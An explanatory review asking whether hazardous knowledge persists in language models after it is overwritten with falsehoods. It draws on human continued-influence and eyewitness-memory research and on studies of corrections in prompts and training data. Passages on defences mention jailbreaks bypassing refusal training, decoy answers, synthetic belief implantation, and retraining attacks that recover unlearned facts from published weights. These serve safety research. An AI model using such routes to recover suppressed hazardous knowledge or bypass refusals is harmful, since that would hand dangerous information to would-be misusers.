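# Does hazardous knowledge still influence a language model after it is overwritten with falsehoods?

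## What it means to overwrite hazardous knowledge with falsehoods

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a great deal of text, some of which covers dangerous subjects such as biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Overwriting is one proposed way to keep this knowledge from people who would misuse it. A developer trains the model further on false statements about the subject until it gives wrong answers where it once gave correct ones. The true statement the model learned first is the *original fact*, and the false statement meant to replace it is the *implanted fact*.

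Overwriting data on a computer disk destroys the old data, but training a language model on falsehoods may leave the original fact in place. The fact may then continue to affect the model's answers, reasoning or internal activity, which is what *residual influence* means here. Psychologists have found a similar *continued influence effect* in people, who often keep reasoning from a piece of information after learning that it was wrong. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on distinctions that the phrase "still influences" tends to obscure.

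### Weights, training and unstated facts

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every *token* (a word or word fragment) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and starting again. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

In *pretraining*, the model predicts each token in a vast body of text from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens a little more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments. For example, "350°F" follows "bake the cake at" in many recipes, so the weights shift until it is the likely continuation. Even modest models require a lot of training text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had 6.9 billion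 weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, but they were not competitive with other open models of their size.

*Finetuning* is further training on a smaller and more selective body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to teach the assistant to refuse certain requests, and to overwrite hazardous knowledge with falsehoods. Finetuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, so much of the earlier learning may remain. Jain and colleagues (2023, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues) write that finetuning typically adds a "wrapper" over capabilities that stay largely unchanged. Their claim is about finetuning in general, and it may not hold when the new text directly contradicts what the model learned earlier.

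The suspicion is reasonable partly because models encode facts that they fail to state, even when no one has tried to hide them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the passage containing a fact, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could usually supply the answer, either by completing the passage or by responding to a question added at the end. Then they asked about the same fact in ordinary questions, with varied wording and in both directions. A model might encode the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail to say which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Letting models reason before answering recovered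 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly available. A wrong answer given without reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme version. They asked three smaller models about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a candidate answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. The gap between internal and expressed knowledge varied considerably between models. It is also unclear whether the models use this internal knowledge, since a classifier can detect a signal that has little effect on a model's own answers.

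### Why a developer might want a wrong answer

Developers usually guard against misuse by finetuning the model to refuse dangerous requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described this refusal training as the primary safeguard and noted that adversaries could bypass it with specially built prompts, known as jailbreaks. More recently, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported on tests in which no chatbot fully withstood attempts to bypass its refusals. Refusal training teaches the model to withhold hazardous knowledge but doesn't remove it, so a person who gets past the refusal gets accurate information.

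Overwriting is meant to make a jailbreak less useful to an attacker. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* that if a model has learned falsehoods about a dangerous subject, an attacker who gets past the standard protections will get misleading material. In their trial, the overwritten model still refused at first, and the falsehoods mattered only once a jailbreak had worked. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, list replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods among the established uses of synthetic document finetuning.

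A convincing false answer may also stop an attacker from trying again, because it looks like success, whereas a refusal clearly shows that the attempt failed. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) builds a defence on this idea by returning harmless text disguised as the forbidden answer. *Training with Honeypots* applies the idea to training and examines whether a model can be trained so that, when an attack succeeds, the output has little practical use. Returning decoy text, as in the first paper, leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged, whereas overwriting aims to make the model give the false answer even if every other defence is removed.

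Overwriting hazardous knowledge works only if the falsehoods replace the dangerous details, because a wrong answer can still contain usable ones. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tested a method that suppresses hazardous knowledge without choosing a replacement. Afterwards the model answered 97.5% of open-ended questions on hazardous biology incorrectly, but at least one of three AI judges still found usable dangerous detail in 16.9% of its responses, compared with 45.0% for the untreated model. Most of the flagged responses must have been wrong answers, since only 2.5% of all responses were correct. A developer who writes the falsehoods deliberately could perhaps do better, but would have to check whether the model's answers still contain such detail. A false answer also misleads only someone who cannot compare it with another source, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether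 malicious users could do that.

Two alternative methods are meant to leave the model without the knowledge. *Filtering* removes the dangerous text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues searched their training data for documents with suspicious combinations of terms and, in the strictest version, removed all of them, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training on the missing subject. However, they could still use hazardous information that someone placed in the prompt, and a developer with a finished model would have to pretrain again to use filtering.

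*Unlearning* aims to remove particular knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Some methods run the training procedure in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable, while others disrupt the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up. Overwriting is loosely a form of unlearning, but it aims to leave the model with a confident false answer rather than no answer. Filtering can provide a *never-learned control*, a model that was never trained on the original fact. Comparison with such a model is the cleanest way to tell whether an overwritten model's suspicious answer comes from memory.

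### Inference, recognition and recovery

The question of whether the original fact still influences the model can mean at least three things: whether the fact still affects the conclusions the model draws on other matters (*inference*), whether the model still treats the fact as true when asked about it directly (*recognition*), or whether further training can bring the fact back (*recovery*).

A cake example shows how these can differ. Wang and colleagues trained models on documents that wrongly said to bake a cake at 450°F instead of 350°F and to use frozen butter instead of butter at room temperature. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used the same 450°F claim.

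To test inference, researchers can ask the model a question that depends on the oven temperature without mentioning it. Slocum and colleagues asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how quickly they wear out. In their published example, the model reasoned from the implanted 450°F. If it had answered 450°F when asked directly but budgeted for ovens at 350°F, the original fact would still have been influencing its conclusions. Their usual score is the *implanted belief rate*, the share of scored responses that fit the implanted fact better than the original one. They exclude ambiguous responses, so a hedged answer does not count as belief in the original fact.

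To test recognition, one can show the model both accounts and ask which is correct, or apply a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that reads internal activity and predicts whether the model treats a statement as true. The cake model might plan the bakery around 450°F and still pick 350°F when it sees both figures. Wang and colleagues found something similar with another implanted falsehood, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Their model used the false law to solve a physics problem, which alone would have suggested that the overwriting had worked, but it identified the true law when they presented both. Slocum and colleagues saw the same discrepancy when they asked a model to criticise a text containing the false law.

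Recovery requires changing the model itself. Suppose the developer retrains the cake model on the correct advice about butter but not on the oven temperature. If the model then answers 350°F when asked for the temperature, that fact was probably still in the weights before the retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced this *retraining test* in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They train a model on some of the overwritten facts, then ask it about others. They report a *recovery rate*, which is the model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining divided by the accuracy that the never-overwritten model reaches after the same retraining.

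The cake is an imperfect case for this test, because a model that knows how ovens work could guess 350°F. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct year is 1948. If the answer had been 1949 instead, the original weights would have come out differently in some predictable way. True removal would eliminate that difference. In symbols,

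I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the weights after the original training, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer. I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another. At zero, even someone with full access to the treated weights would learn nothing from them about which year is right. No one can compute this directly for a real model, so the retraining test serves as an estimate. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that the information was still there, while low accuracy may only mean that this particular retraining failed to bring it out.

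A model could thus budget for 450°F, choose 450°F over 350°F when it sees both, and return to 350°F after a little training on butter. It would pass the inference and recognition tests but fail the recovery test. Recovery is probably the most important result if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. It matters much less for the comparison with human psychology, because the continued influence effect concerns what people infer, and a fact that reappears only after retraining has not influenced anything before then.

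Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of seeing residual influence when the model never learned the original fact. A model that never saw a correct cake recipe might still infer, from what it knows about sugar and flour, that 450°F would scorch a cake. Researchers need a control model that never learned the fact to distinguish such inference from residual influence.

The term "recognition" also needs care, because it sounds like a claim about what the model believes. Wang and colleagues use "belief" loosely, to mean behaviour that fits a claim across a wide range of contexts, and acknowledge uncertainty about whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Sutradhar and Roger point out that training can teach a model to say it believes something, so behaviour alone cannot prove that it does. Internal activity is therefore worth examining too, though probe results also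 have to be interpreted.

### The order of truth and falsehood

In studies of the continued influence effect, people first receive a false report and then a correction that withdraws it. They know the report has been replaced, but it still influences their reasoning when they answer questions afterwards. Overwriting reverses the order. The model learns the truth in pretraining and the falsehood later, in finetuning, without being told that anything has changed. Wang and colleagues train on their synthetic documents as if they were more pretraining data, and those documents present 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes.

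This affects what it would mean for the original fact to persist. A person who relies on a withdrawn report has failed to act on a correction, but the overwritten model has received no correction, only a second body of text that conflicts with the first. The original fact, 350°F, might also persist because it fits with everything else the model has learned about browning, baking times and scorched sugar. A withdrawn falsehood does not generally have such support. Successful overwriting also makes the model less accurate, whereas a person who stops relying on the withdrawn report becomes more accurate.

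Slocum and colleagues tested a variation that is closer to the human sequence. They told overwritten models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The models thus received the truth, then the falsehood, then a warning, and the last two steps resemble the report and its withdrawal. The warning lowered the implanted belief rate only slightly. This is evidence about the persistence of the falsehood, not of the knowledge it overwrote. The warning was also vaguer than an ordinary correction because it did not identify the false statement.

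The comparison between overwritten models and misinformed people therefore needs evidence. To support it, an overwritten model would have to state the implanted falsehood when asked directly but still draw conclusions elsewhere that depend on the original fact, and do so more often than a model that never learned that fact. Finding the original fact in the model's weights would not be enough to support the comparison.

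## How superseded information keeps influencing people

Psychologists gave people a news story, then withdrew part of it, and found that people's direct answers and inferences can diverge in this way. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow designed the standard experiment in 1988, Johnson and Seifert developed it further in the early 1990s, and researchers still use its story about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

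Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of 13 short messages, one per page, about the investigation of a warehouse fire. The students could not turn back to earlier pages. For two of the three groups, the fifth message said that a storage closet in the warehouse had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The immediate-correction group read in the next message that this was wrong and the closet had been empty. The delayed-correction group read the correction in message 12. The control group's fifth message said only that the closet was empty, so this group is comparable to a language model that never learned the hazardous knowledge. Other messages described features of the fire that paint and gas would explain well, such as explosions and toxic fumes.

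After reading, the students wrote a summary, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions covered facts in the messages, ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurance claim might fail, and the last two checked whether the students had noticed a correction. A scorer who did not know which group each student was in then counted how often the student mentioned the paint or gas as if it had been there, and how many of the inferences assumed careless storage. For example, a student who wrote that the insurer might blame the owner's carelessness was still relying on the withdrawn report, even without mentioning paint.

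| Average per student | Delayed correction | Immediate correction | Never told of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to the paint or gas | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Inferences assuming careless storage | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Share who recalled the correction | 100% | 90.9% | – |

Both correction groups scored well above the control group, and the timing of the correction made no significant difference. Almost everyone remembered the correction, and the pattern was the same without the few who didn't. The groups remembered the rest of the story equally well, so generally poor memory cannot explain the result.

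The control group scored above zero because a person who has never heard of paint in the closet may still suggest something flammable when asked about an explosion. The continued influence effect is therefore the difference between each corrected group and the control group, which was 1.7 references after a delayed correction and 2.5 after an immediate one.

Johnson and Seifert included the immediate correction to test a common explanation of the effect, that people draw conclusions from a false report before it is corrected and then fail to revise all of them. Students who read the correction on the next page had little time to draw such conclusions, yet the effect was just as strong. They probably drew conclusions from the paint and gas after learning that neither was there, although the experiment did not record when they drew each one.

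*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) showed that a direct question can miss information that people readily use when answering indirect ones. Of 61 students, 64.5% referred at least once to the paint or gas as if it were real, but only 13.1% named it when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. These percentages include students who never saw a correction, so they do not measure continued influence.

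### Why a correction can fail

One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of the event. As people read, they build a *mental model* of what happened and what caused what. The paint and gas explain the explosions and fumes, and a message saying that the closet was empty removes that explanation without replacing it. On this account, people keep using the discredited cause because they prefer a complete story with an error to an accurate one with a gap.

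Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiments support this explanation. In one, some students read that the closet was empty but that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Of these students, 80% could recall what the shop sold, but they averaged only 1.13 inferences involving such materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet averaged 3.40 if a later message withdrew the claim and 3.88 if none did. Having paint and gas in mind was evidently not enough to make students use them in inferences. They did so when the materials had a causal role in the story, whether or not the report was later withdrawn.

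If a missing cause is the problem, supplying another cause should help. In a second experiment, with 81 students, one group read both that the closet had been empty and that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. This group averaged 2.60 inferences based on the paint and gas, compared with 4.14 for students who read only the correction. Students who read about the rags but never heard of paint or gas in the closet averaged 2.10, not much lower than the first group.

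Even when given a replacement cause, people still mentioned the old one. The students who learned about the rags made an average of 3.25 direct references to the paint and gas, compared with 0.29 among students who had never heard of the paint and gas. The students seem to have used the new cause to explain the fire while still remembering the old one and mentioning it in their answers. Overwriting a language model also replaces the original fact with a new one. If models behave like these students, overwriting a fact should affect their inferences more than simply denying it would, but the original fact might still appear in their answers.

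*(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Connor Desai, 2018) reviews two findings that also fit the mental-model explanation. In a brain-imaging study, Gordon and colleagues (2017) played people short fictional news reports. The same sentence produced less activity in regions associated with combining verbal information when it served as a retraction than when it did not. Brydges and colleagues (2018) found that a person's working memory capacity, which matters for integrating new information, predicted the strength of the effect.

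A rival explanation is that people store both the false report and its correction but may recall only the report when they answer. The report comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, whereas remembering that it was false takes effort. Psychologists sometimes describe the correction as a "negation tag" attached to the report, and a person who recalls the report without its tag will treat it as true.

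If this retrieval explanation is right, the effect should be stronger when effortful recollection is harder. Connor Desai describes a 2017 study by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky in which belief in corrected myths was higher among older adults and after longer delays. More detailed corrections in that study had longer-lasting effects. Ecker and colleagues (2011) found that repeating the misinformation, which makes it more familiar, strengthened its continued influence.

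Students in the warehouse experiment may not have thought of the correction each time they made an inference about the fire, even though over 90% of them recalled it in a written summary or when a question prompted them to. Someone who can answer "Did you notice any corrections?" may still not think of the correction when asked what made the fire so intense.

Ecker and colleagues (2017) found that corrections worked best when they explicitly restated the misinformation. If familiarity alone explained why misinformation keeps influencing people, repeating it should have done harm, so familiarity is not the full explanation either. In three experiments by Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), reported in *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news*, people read false headlines and later saw the facts. They remembered the facts better when they could recall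 both the false headline and the correction. This suggests that linking the two in memory helps. This result is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a reminder could help people revise a mental model or simply make the correction easier to recall later.

### When it is reasonable to keep believing

Both explanations treat continued influence as a mistake. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that it need not be one. A correction is itself only a report, and a careful reader might doubt it. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for how evidence should change a probability. Let H be the claim that the closet held paint and gas, R₁ the report that it did, and R₂ the later report that it did not. The odds of H after both reports should be

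odds(H | R₁, R₂) = odds(H) × [P(R₁ | H) / P(R₁ | not H)] × [P(R₂ | R₁, H) / P(R₂ | R₁, not H)].

Each bracket measures how strongly a report favours H. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, that the closet held paint and gas. If the first report is four times as likely when H is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. A correction four times as likely when H is false as when it is true would bring the reader back to 20%. A correction only twice as likely would leave the reader at 1 to 2, or about 33%. This reader has weighed both reports correctly but is still more inclined to believe the closet held paint and gas than someone who read neither.

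A correction might carry less weight because the probability of R₂ depends on R₁, as the last bracket shows. The second source usually knows what the first one said, so the two reports are not independent. Often both reports come from the same source, and an investigator who has just admitted a mistake may look less reliable the second time.

In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) built such a model from the judgements of 101 people, who read four short news scenarios and estimated how likely each source was to make an error. In the model, belief in the original claim stayed above its starting level after the correction, while trust in the sources fell. The participants also lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other or themselves, but their belief in the original claim fell further than in the model,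 to below its starting level. Desai and colleagues, who also studied 101 people, report that the group as a whole showed the usual continued influence and accepted the assumptions that make it rational, but that very few individuals carried out the full calculation. Continued influence can thus be reasonable in principle, but it is less clear that people show it because they have reasoned this way.

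There is stronger evidence that doubting a correction plays some part in people's continued reliance on misinformation. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) gave people a story about a minibus accident that first described the passengers as elderly and later corrected this. More than 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it, according to Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. These doubters relied on the misinformation about as much as people who had never received a correction. Testing whether people remember a correction is therefore a poor way to find out whether they accept it.

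Mock trials provide similar evidence. In an experiment described by Connor Desai, Kassin and Sommers (1997) told mock jurors to disregard a wiretap recording. Jurors who were told the tape was inaudible returned guilty verdicts no more often than people who had never learned of it. Guilty verdicts were twice as common when jurors were told that the police had obtained the tape illegally. An illegal recording can still be accurate, and the jurors apparently kept using evidence they had no reason to think false.

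The three explanations are compatible, and different people could show the same effect for different reasons. The mental-model explanation concerns how a fact connects with everything that depends on it. It seems the easiest to apply to language models, because overwriting involves no retraction that a model could forget or distrust. The next section discusses whether a model handles a falsehood and its correction as people do when both appear in a prompt.

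### How large the effect is and what reduces it

The early experiments probably make continued influence look larger than it usually is. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated an experiment from Johnson and Seifert (1994) with a French translation of the warehouse story. Of the 44 people they tested online, 21 read the false report and its correction, and 23 never saw the false report. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers according to how plausible they found them. People who had read the false report gave the answers based on paint and gas 21.7 of the 60 points, and the others gave them 15.8. An even split would have given those answers 15 points, close to what people who never saw the false report gave them.

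The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 experiment. There were so few participants that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29. Laurent and colleagues also changed the format from open questions to multiple choice. Even so, their result is closer to the wider literature than the 1994 result. They cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky as showing that the effect is generally small and varies with the conditions. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, which found that corrections reduce belief in misinformation by a moderate amount, so some influence usually remains.

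Connor Desai is more sceptical and calls the effect "a tenuous claim" based on a small set of unrepresentative stories. The warehouse story mentions oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which all fit the withdrawn cause, so a reader could reasonably think paint explains them better than an empty closet does. The questions also pressure people to answer. Someone asked what caused the toxic fumes may mention paint without believing it, because the story offers no other cause. In experiments with several stories, Connor Desai found continued influence in some but not others.

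The choice of control group matters too. In experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), a control group read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas had been empty. These people referred to the paint and gas as often as those who had also read the false report. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that a mention within a correction is enough to influence people. Laurent and colleagues point out that the correction could also have worked completely, with both groups guessing. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because every group had encountered the idea.

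Outside the laboratory, the causes are even harder to separate. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) describes how American advertisements falsely promoted Listerine, a mouthwash, as a remedy for colds and sore throats for over 50 years. A regulator required the company to retract the claim in television advertisements, which ran for 16 months between 1978 and 1980. Belief in the claim fell significantly, but 42% of Listerine users still thought the company promoted it as an effective cold remedy. Many of them may never have noticed the retraction, which lasted five seconds in the middle of each advertisement.

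Warnings help somewhat. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, warned people that a story they were about to read might mislead them. A detailed explanation of the continued influence effect made people rely less on the withdrawn information, while a general reminder that the media do not always check facts was less effective. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative cause reduced the effect further but did not eliminate it.

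Explaining where the falsehood came from appears to add little. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) presented the warehouse fire to 365 people as a series of social media posts. They rewrote the surrounding details so that these did not favour the withdrawn cause. Some people learned that the false report was a deliberate lie and others that it was an honest mistake. Connor Desai and Reimers found no evidence that either explanation worked better than only saying that the report was false. A second experiment added a story about a van crash, for which the continued influence effect was much weaker.

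### The return of old beliefs

Most of these experiments test people within minutes of the correction, but the correction's effect also fades, which Swire-Thompson and colleagues call *belief regression*. They asked 612 Americans to rate 16 false and 16 true statements from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). About two thirds of the participants then read corrections of the false statements and confirmations of the true ones, each with a reputable source and an explanation. Everyone rated the statements again immediately and one month later.

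To measure how much of a correction's effect a person had lost, the researchers calculated

b = (d − i) / (p − i),

where p is the person's belief before the correction, i is belief immediately afterwards and d is belief after the delay. Someone whose rating fell from 8 to 2 and then climbed back to 5 would score 0.5, having lost half the benefit. A score of 1 means that the belief has returned completely.

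Corrections worked very well at first, but belief drifted back over the next month. After adjusting for measurement error, memory for whether a statement had been labelled true or false accounted for 66% of the variation in how far belief drifted back. The share of people who remembered the correction but disagreed with it stayed about the same, while the share who had forgotten it quadrupled. After a month, 57% of the people who believed a false statement thought the researchers had told them it was true.

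People who believe a statement may simply assume that the researchers endorsed it, so belief may shape what they report remembering, as well as memory shaping belief. Swire-Thompson and colleagues asked half of the corrected participants about memory first and half about belief first, and the order made no difference. This makes it less likely that one answer directly prompted the other, but people could still have reconstructed what they had read from what they now believed.

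Belief regression has no close counterpart in a finished language model. A person's memory of a correction fades with time, whereas a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. If further training brought back the original fact, the outcome would resemble belief regression, but the cause would differ.

### A true event followed by a false suggestion

In all of the experiments described so far, the falsehood came first. Research on eyewitness memory uses the same order as overwriting, in that people see an event and then receive false information about it. In a 1974 study by Loftus and Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and then answered questions about it. Those who were asked about the cars that "smashed into" each other were more likely to report broken glass than those who were asked with a milder verb such as "hit", although the film showed none.

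In later experiments, people saw an event and then read an account that contradicted one detail. For example, they might see slides of a burglar handling a hammer and then read that the tool was a screwdriver. When asked to choose between the two, they picked the hammer less often than people whose account mentioned only "a tool". This drop in accuracy is called the *misinformation effect*.

Psychologists disagreed about what had happened to the memory of the hammer. *Editing misleading information from memory* (Christiaansen and Ochalek, 1983) describes two possibilities: the original and the suggested detail might both remain in memory, with the suggestion easier to recall, or the suggestion might permanently replace the original. Elizabeth Loftus favoured replacement because she had tried several ways of recovering the original memories and all had failed. Christiaansen and Ochalek reported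 evidence that the two coexist. Failed attempts at recovery are weak evidence for replacement because, as with the retraining test, another method might have succeeded.

McCloskey and Zaragoza made a more fundamental objection in 1985. They argued that the usual test would show lower accuracy even if the false suggestion had not harmed anyone's memory. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 out of 100 people remember the hammer. Without a misleading suggestion, the other 60 guess and half of them are right, so 70 people choose the hammer.

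Now suppose that another 100 people read about a screwdriver, and again 40 remember the hammer. Of the other 60, 30 remember the screwdriver from the account and choose it. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 are right, which brings the total to 55 correct answers. If 10 of the people who remember the hammer trust the written account over their own memory, the total falls to 45. Accuracy has dropped from 70% to 45%, although 40 people in each group remember the hammer.

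McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the suggested answer from the test. Participants chose between the hammer and a new tool, such as a wrench, that appeared in neither the slides nor the account, so remembering the screwdriver no longer gave anyone a reason to choose wrongly. If the original memories are intact, the 40 people who remember the hammer choose it, half of the other 60 guess correctly, and the misled group scores 70%, the same as the control group. If the suggestion erased half of those memories, only 20 people remember the hammer, 40 of the other 80 guess correctly, and the misled group scores 60%.

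In McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, misled participants did about as well as controls. They concluded that misleading information changes what people report without damaging the original memory. For an overwritten model, the equivalent would be to ask for the baking temperature and offer 350°F and a third figure, but not the implanted 450°F.

Their result did not end the dispute, because picking a hammer over a wrench is fairly easy and a weakened memory might be enough for it. Later researchers asked people to recall the details instead of choosing from a list, and found that people remembered details less well when they had been misled about them. The researchers concluded that guessing and biased responding could not fully explain this. They also found that people sometimes confused what they had seen with what they had read. A false suggestion can probably make the original memory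 harder to retrieve without erasing it.

Other research shows that whether people seem to have forgotten something depends partly on how their memory is tested. In *directed forgetting* experiments, participants study a list of words and are then told to forget it. As Connor Desai explains, they later recall fewer of those words, but they can still access them in other tests, such as recognising the words or completing fragments of them.

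Eyewitness experiments concern a single scene that people saw briefly, whereas hazardous knowledge in a language model is general knowledge that may have appeared many times in its training data. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) came closer to this by having people read short fictional stories that contained false statements about the world. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that readers later gave these false statements as answers to quiz questions, even when the statements contradicted common knowledge. Most readers knew that the answer had appeared in the story, but they also tended to think they had known it beforehand. Marsh and Fazio (2006) found that warning readers in advance did not help. Readers picked up fewer falsehoods only when they had to press a key every time they noticed one.

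These quiz questions and the tests with the hammer and the screwdriver ask for the fact itself, so they do not show whether people who have absorbed a falsehood still draw conclusions from the truth. The warehouse experiments do measure such conclusions, but the superseded information in them is false. Predicting from human behaviour how much overwritten knowledge still influences a model would require an experiment in which people are given a falsehood that contradicts a well-known truth, then answer questions that depend on that truth but do not ask for it.

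## What happens when a language model is shown a falsehood and its correction

A language model can encounter a falsehood and its correction in its prompt or in its training data. It can refer to both texts while it answers if they are in its prompt, but after training it can use only what its weights retain from them. Models still make mistakes with corrections in prompts, but they handle them much better than corrections in training data.

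### Corrections in the prompt

The simplest experiments change a value several times and ask for the latest one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, long prompts that repeatedly reassigned a variable. The model was almost always right when the value never changed, but its accuracy fell as earlier values accumulated, even in prompts of the same length. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the right variable. *Unable to Forget* (2025) also traces most such errors to earlier values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it covered, earlier information interfered with later information more than the reverse. People learning pairs of items usually show the opposite pattern.

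The current value was still available inside the model. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to read it from the model's internal activity just before the answer. Even when Qwen answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, compared with at most 6.4% when the researchers shuffled the labels. This sounds like a person who remembers the correction and still blames the paint, but the cause seems to be different. A language model draws on earlier text through *attention*, which gives each earlier token a weight, and the old values were taking too much of it. In a simplified model where the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention,

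P(current) = r / (r + k),

where k is the number of old values and r is how many times more attention the current value gets than each old one. If r is 3, the model gives the current value 75% of the time against one old value but only 25% of the time against nine. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors without retraining.

Repeating the old value can also make a model more likely to return it. Some prompts included a reminder that an earlier preference no longer applied. Moving that reminder closer to the question, with the wording unchanged, raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either version. People, unlike Qwen, benefit when a correction restates the misinformation.

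Newer models handle far more updates. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly when each prompt contained 256 old values. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave only 9 and 18 correct answers out of 40 on logs of 2,048 linked operations, but that task required working out a long chain of moves as well as ignoring old information.

In the test most like the warehouse questions, Guo and colleagues asked models to choose an action in purchasing and scheduling problems. Some constraints changed partway through each problem, so that only one action was best by the end. Four reasoning models each chose that action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and their other responses were invalid, failed or cut off. These models evidently used the updated constraints. However, the outdated constraints were true when first stated, so the test measures updating rather than resistance to a falsehood.

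*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added plausible but wrong equations to 400 maths problems and scored eight models on the problems that each could solve without them. When told to correct any misinformation, the models corrected it accurately in 48.25% of cases, corrected it wrongly or only partly in 34.75%, and did not try in 17%. They still followed the wrong equations 31% of the time. Accuracy fell by between 10% (GPT-4o-mini) and 72% (one of the Mixtral models) relative to the original problems. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models are probably less affected.

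The instruction did not identify the faulty equation, so it was closer to a general warning than a correction. Feng and colleagues also inserted accurate corrections at different points in the models' reasoning. Corrections in the first tenth of the steps helped most, and for the smallest model a later correction could be worse than none. Timing did not matter for people who read the warehouse story, but a model's later steps build on the ones it has already written, so it may fail to revise conclusions it drew before the correction. Finetuning GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that corrected the error in the first step raised its accuracy on the misleading problems from about 86% to 95%.

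Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, report an asymmetry that looks like continued influence. They asked four small models a question, showed them answers from six simulated peers and asked again. Models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all the peers were wrong, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed. Unanimous correct peers led them to fix 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%. Qu and colleagues relate this to the finding that corrections without explanations work poorly in people. But the asymmetry may partly reflect difficulty, since the questions the models first got wrong were probably harder. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a statement the models have accepted is withdrawn. The results varied a lot between models, with one abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers and another 18.4%.

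A false statement in a prompt also differs from one in training because the model can identify its source. Sutradhar and Roger gave Qwen3-8B false facts in its prompt. When the model used one, it almost always named the prompt as the source, and words such as "false" and "wrong" became more prominent in its internal activity. A copy trained on documents asserting a particular falsehood showed no such sign for that falsehood but still did for others.

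### Corrections in the training data

Warnings that a claim is false can fail almost completely in training, even when they work in a prompt. Mayne and colleagues (2026) call this *Negation Neglect*. They finetuned models on thousands of synthetic documents about each of six fabricated claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents told each story as if it were true but warned that it was false. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, belief in the claims rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% afterwards, compared with 92.4% after training on documents without warnings.

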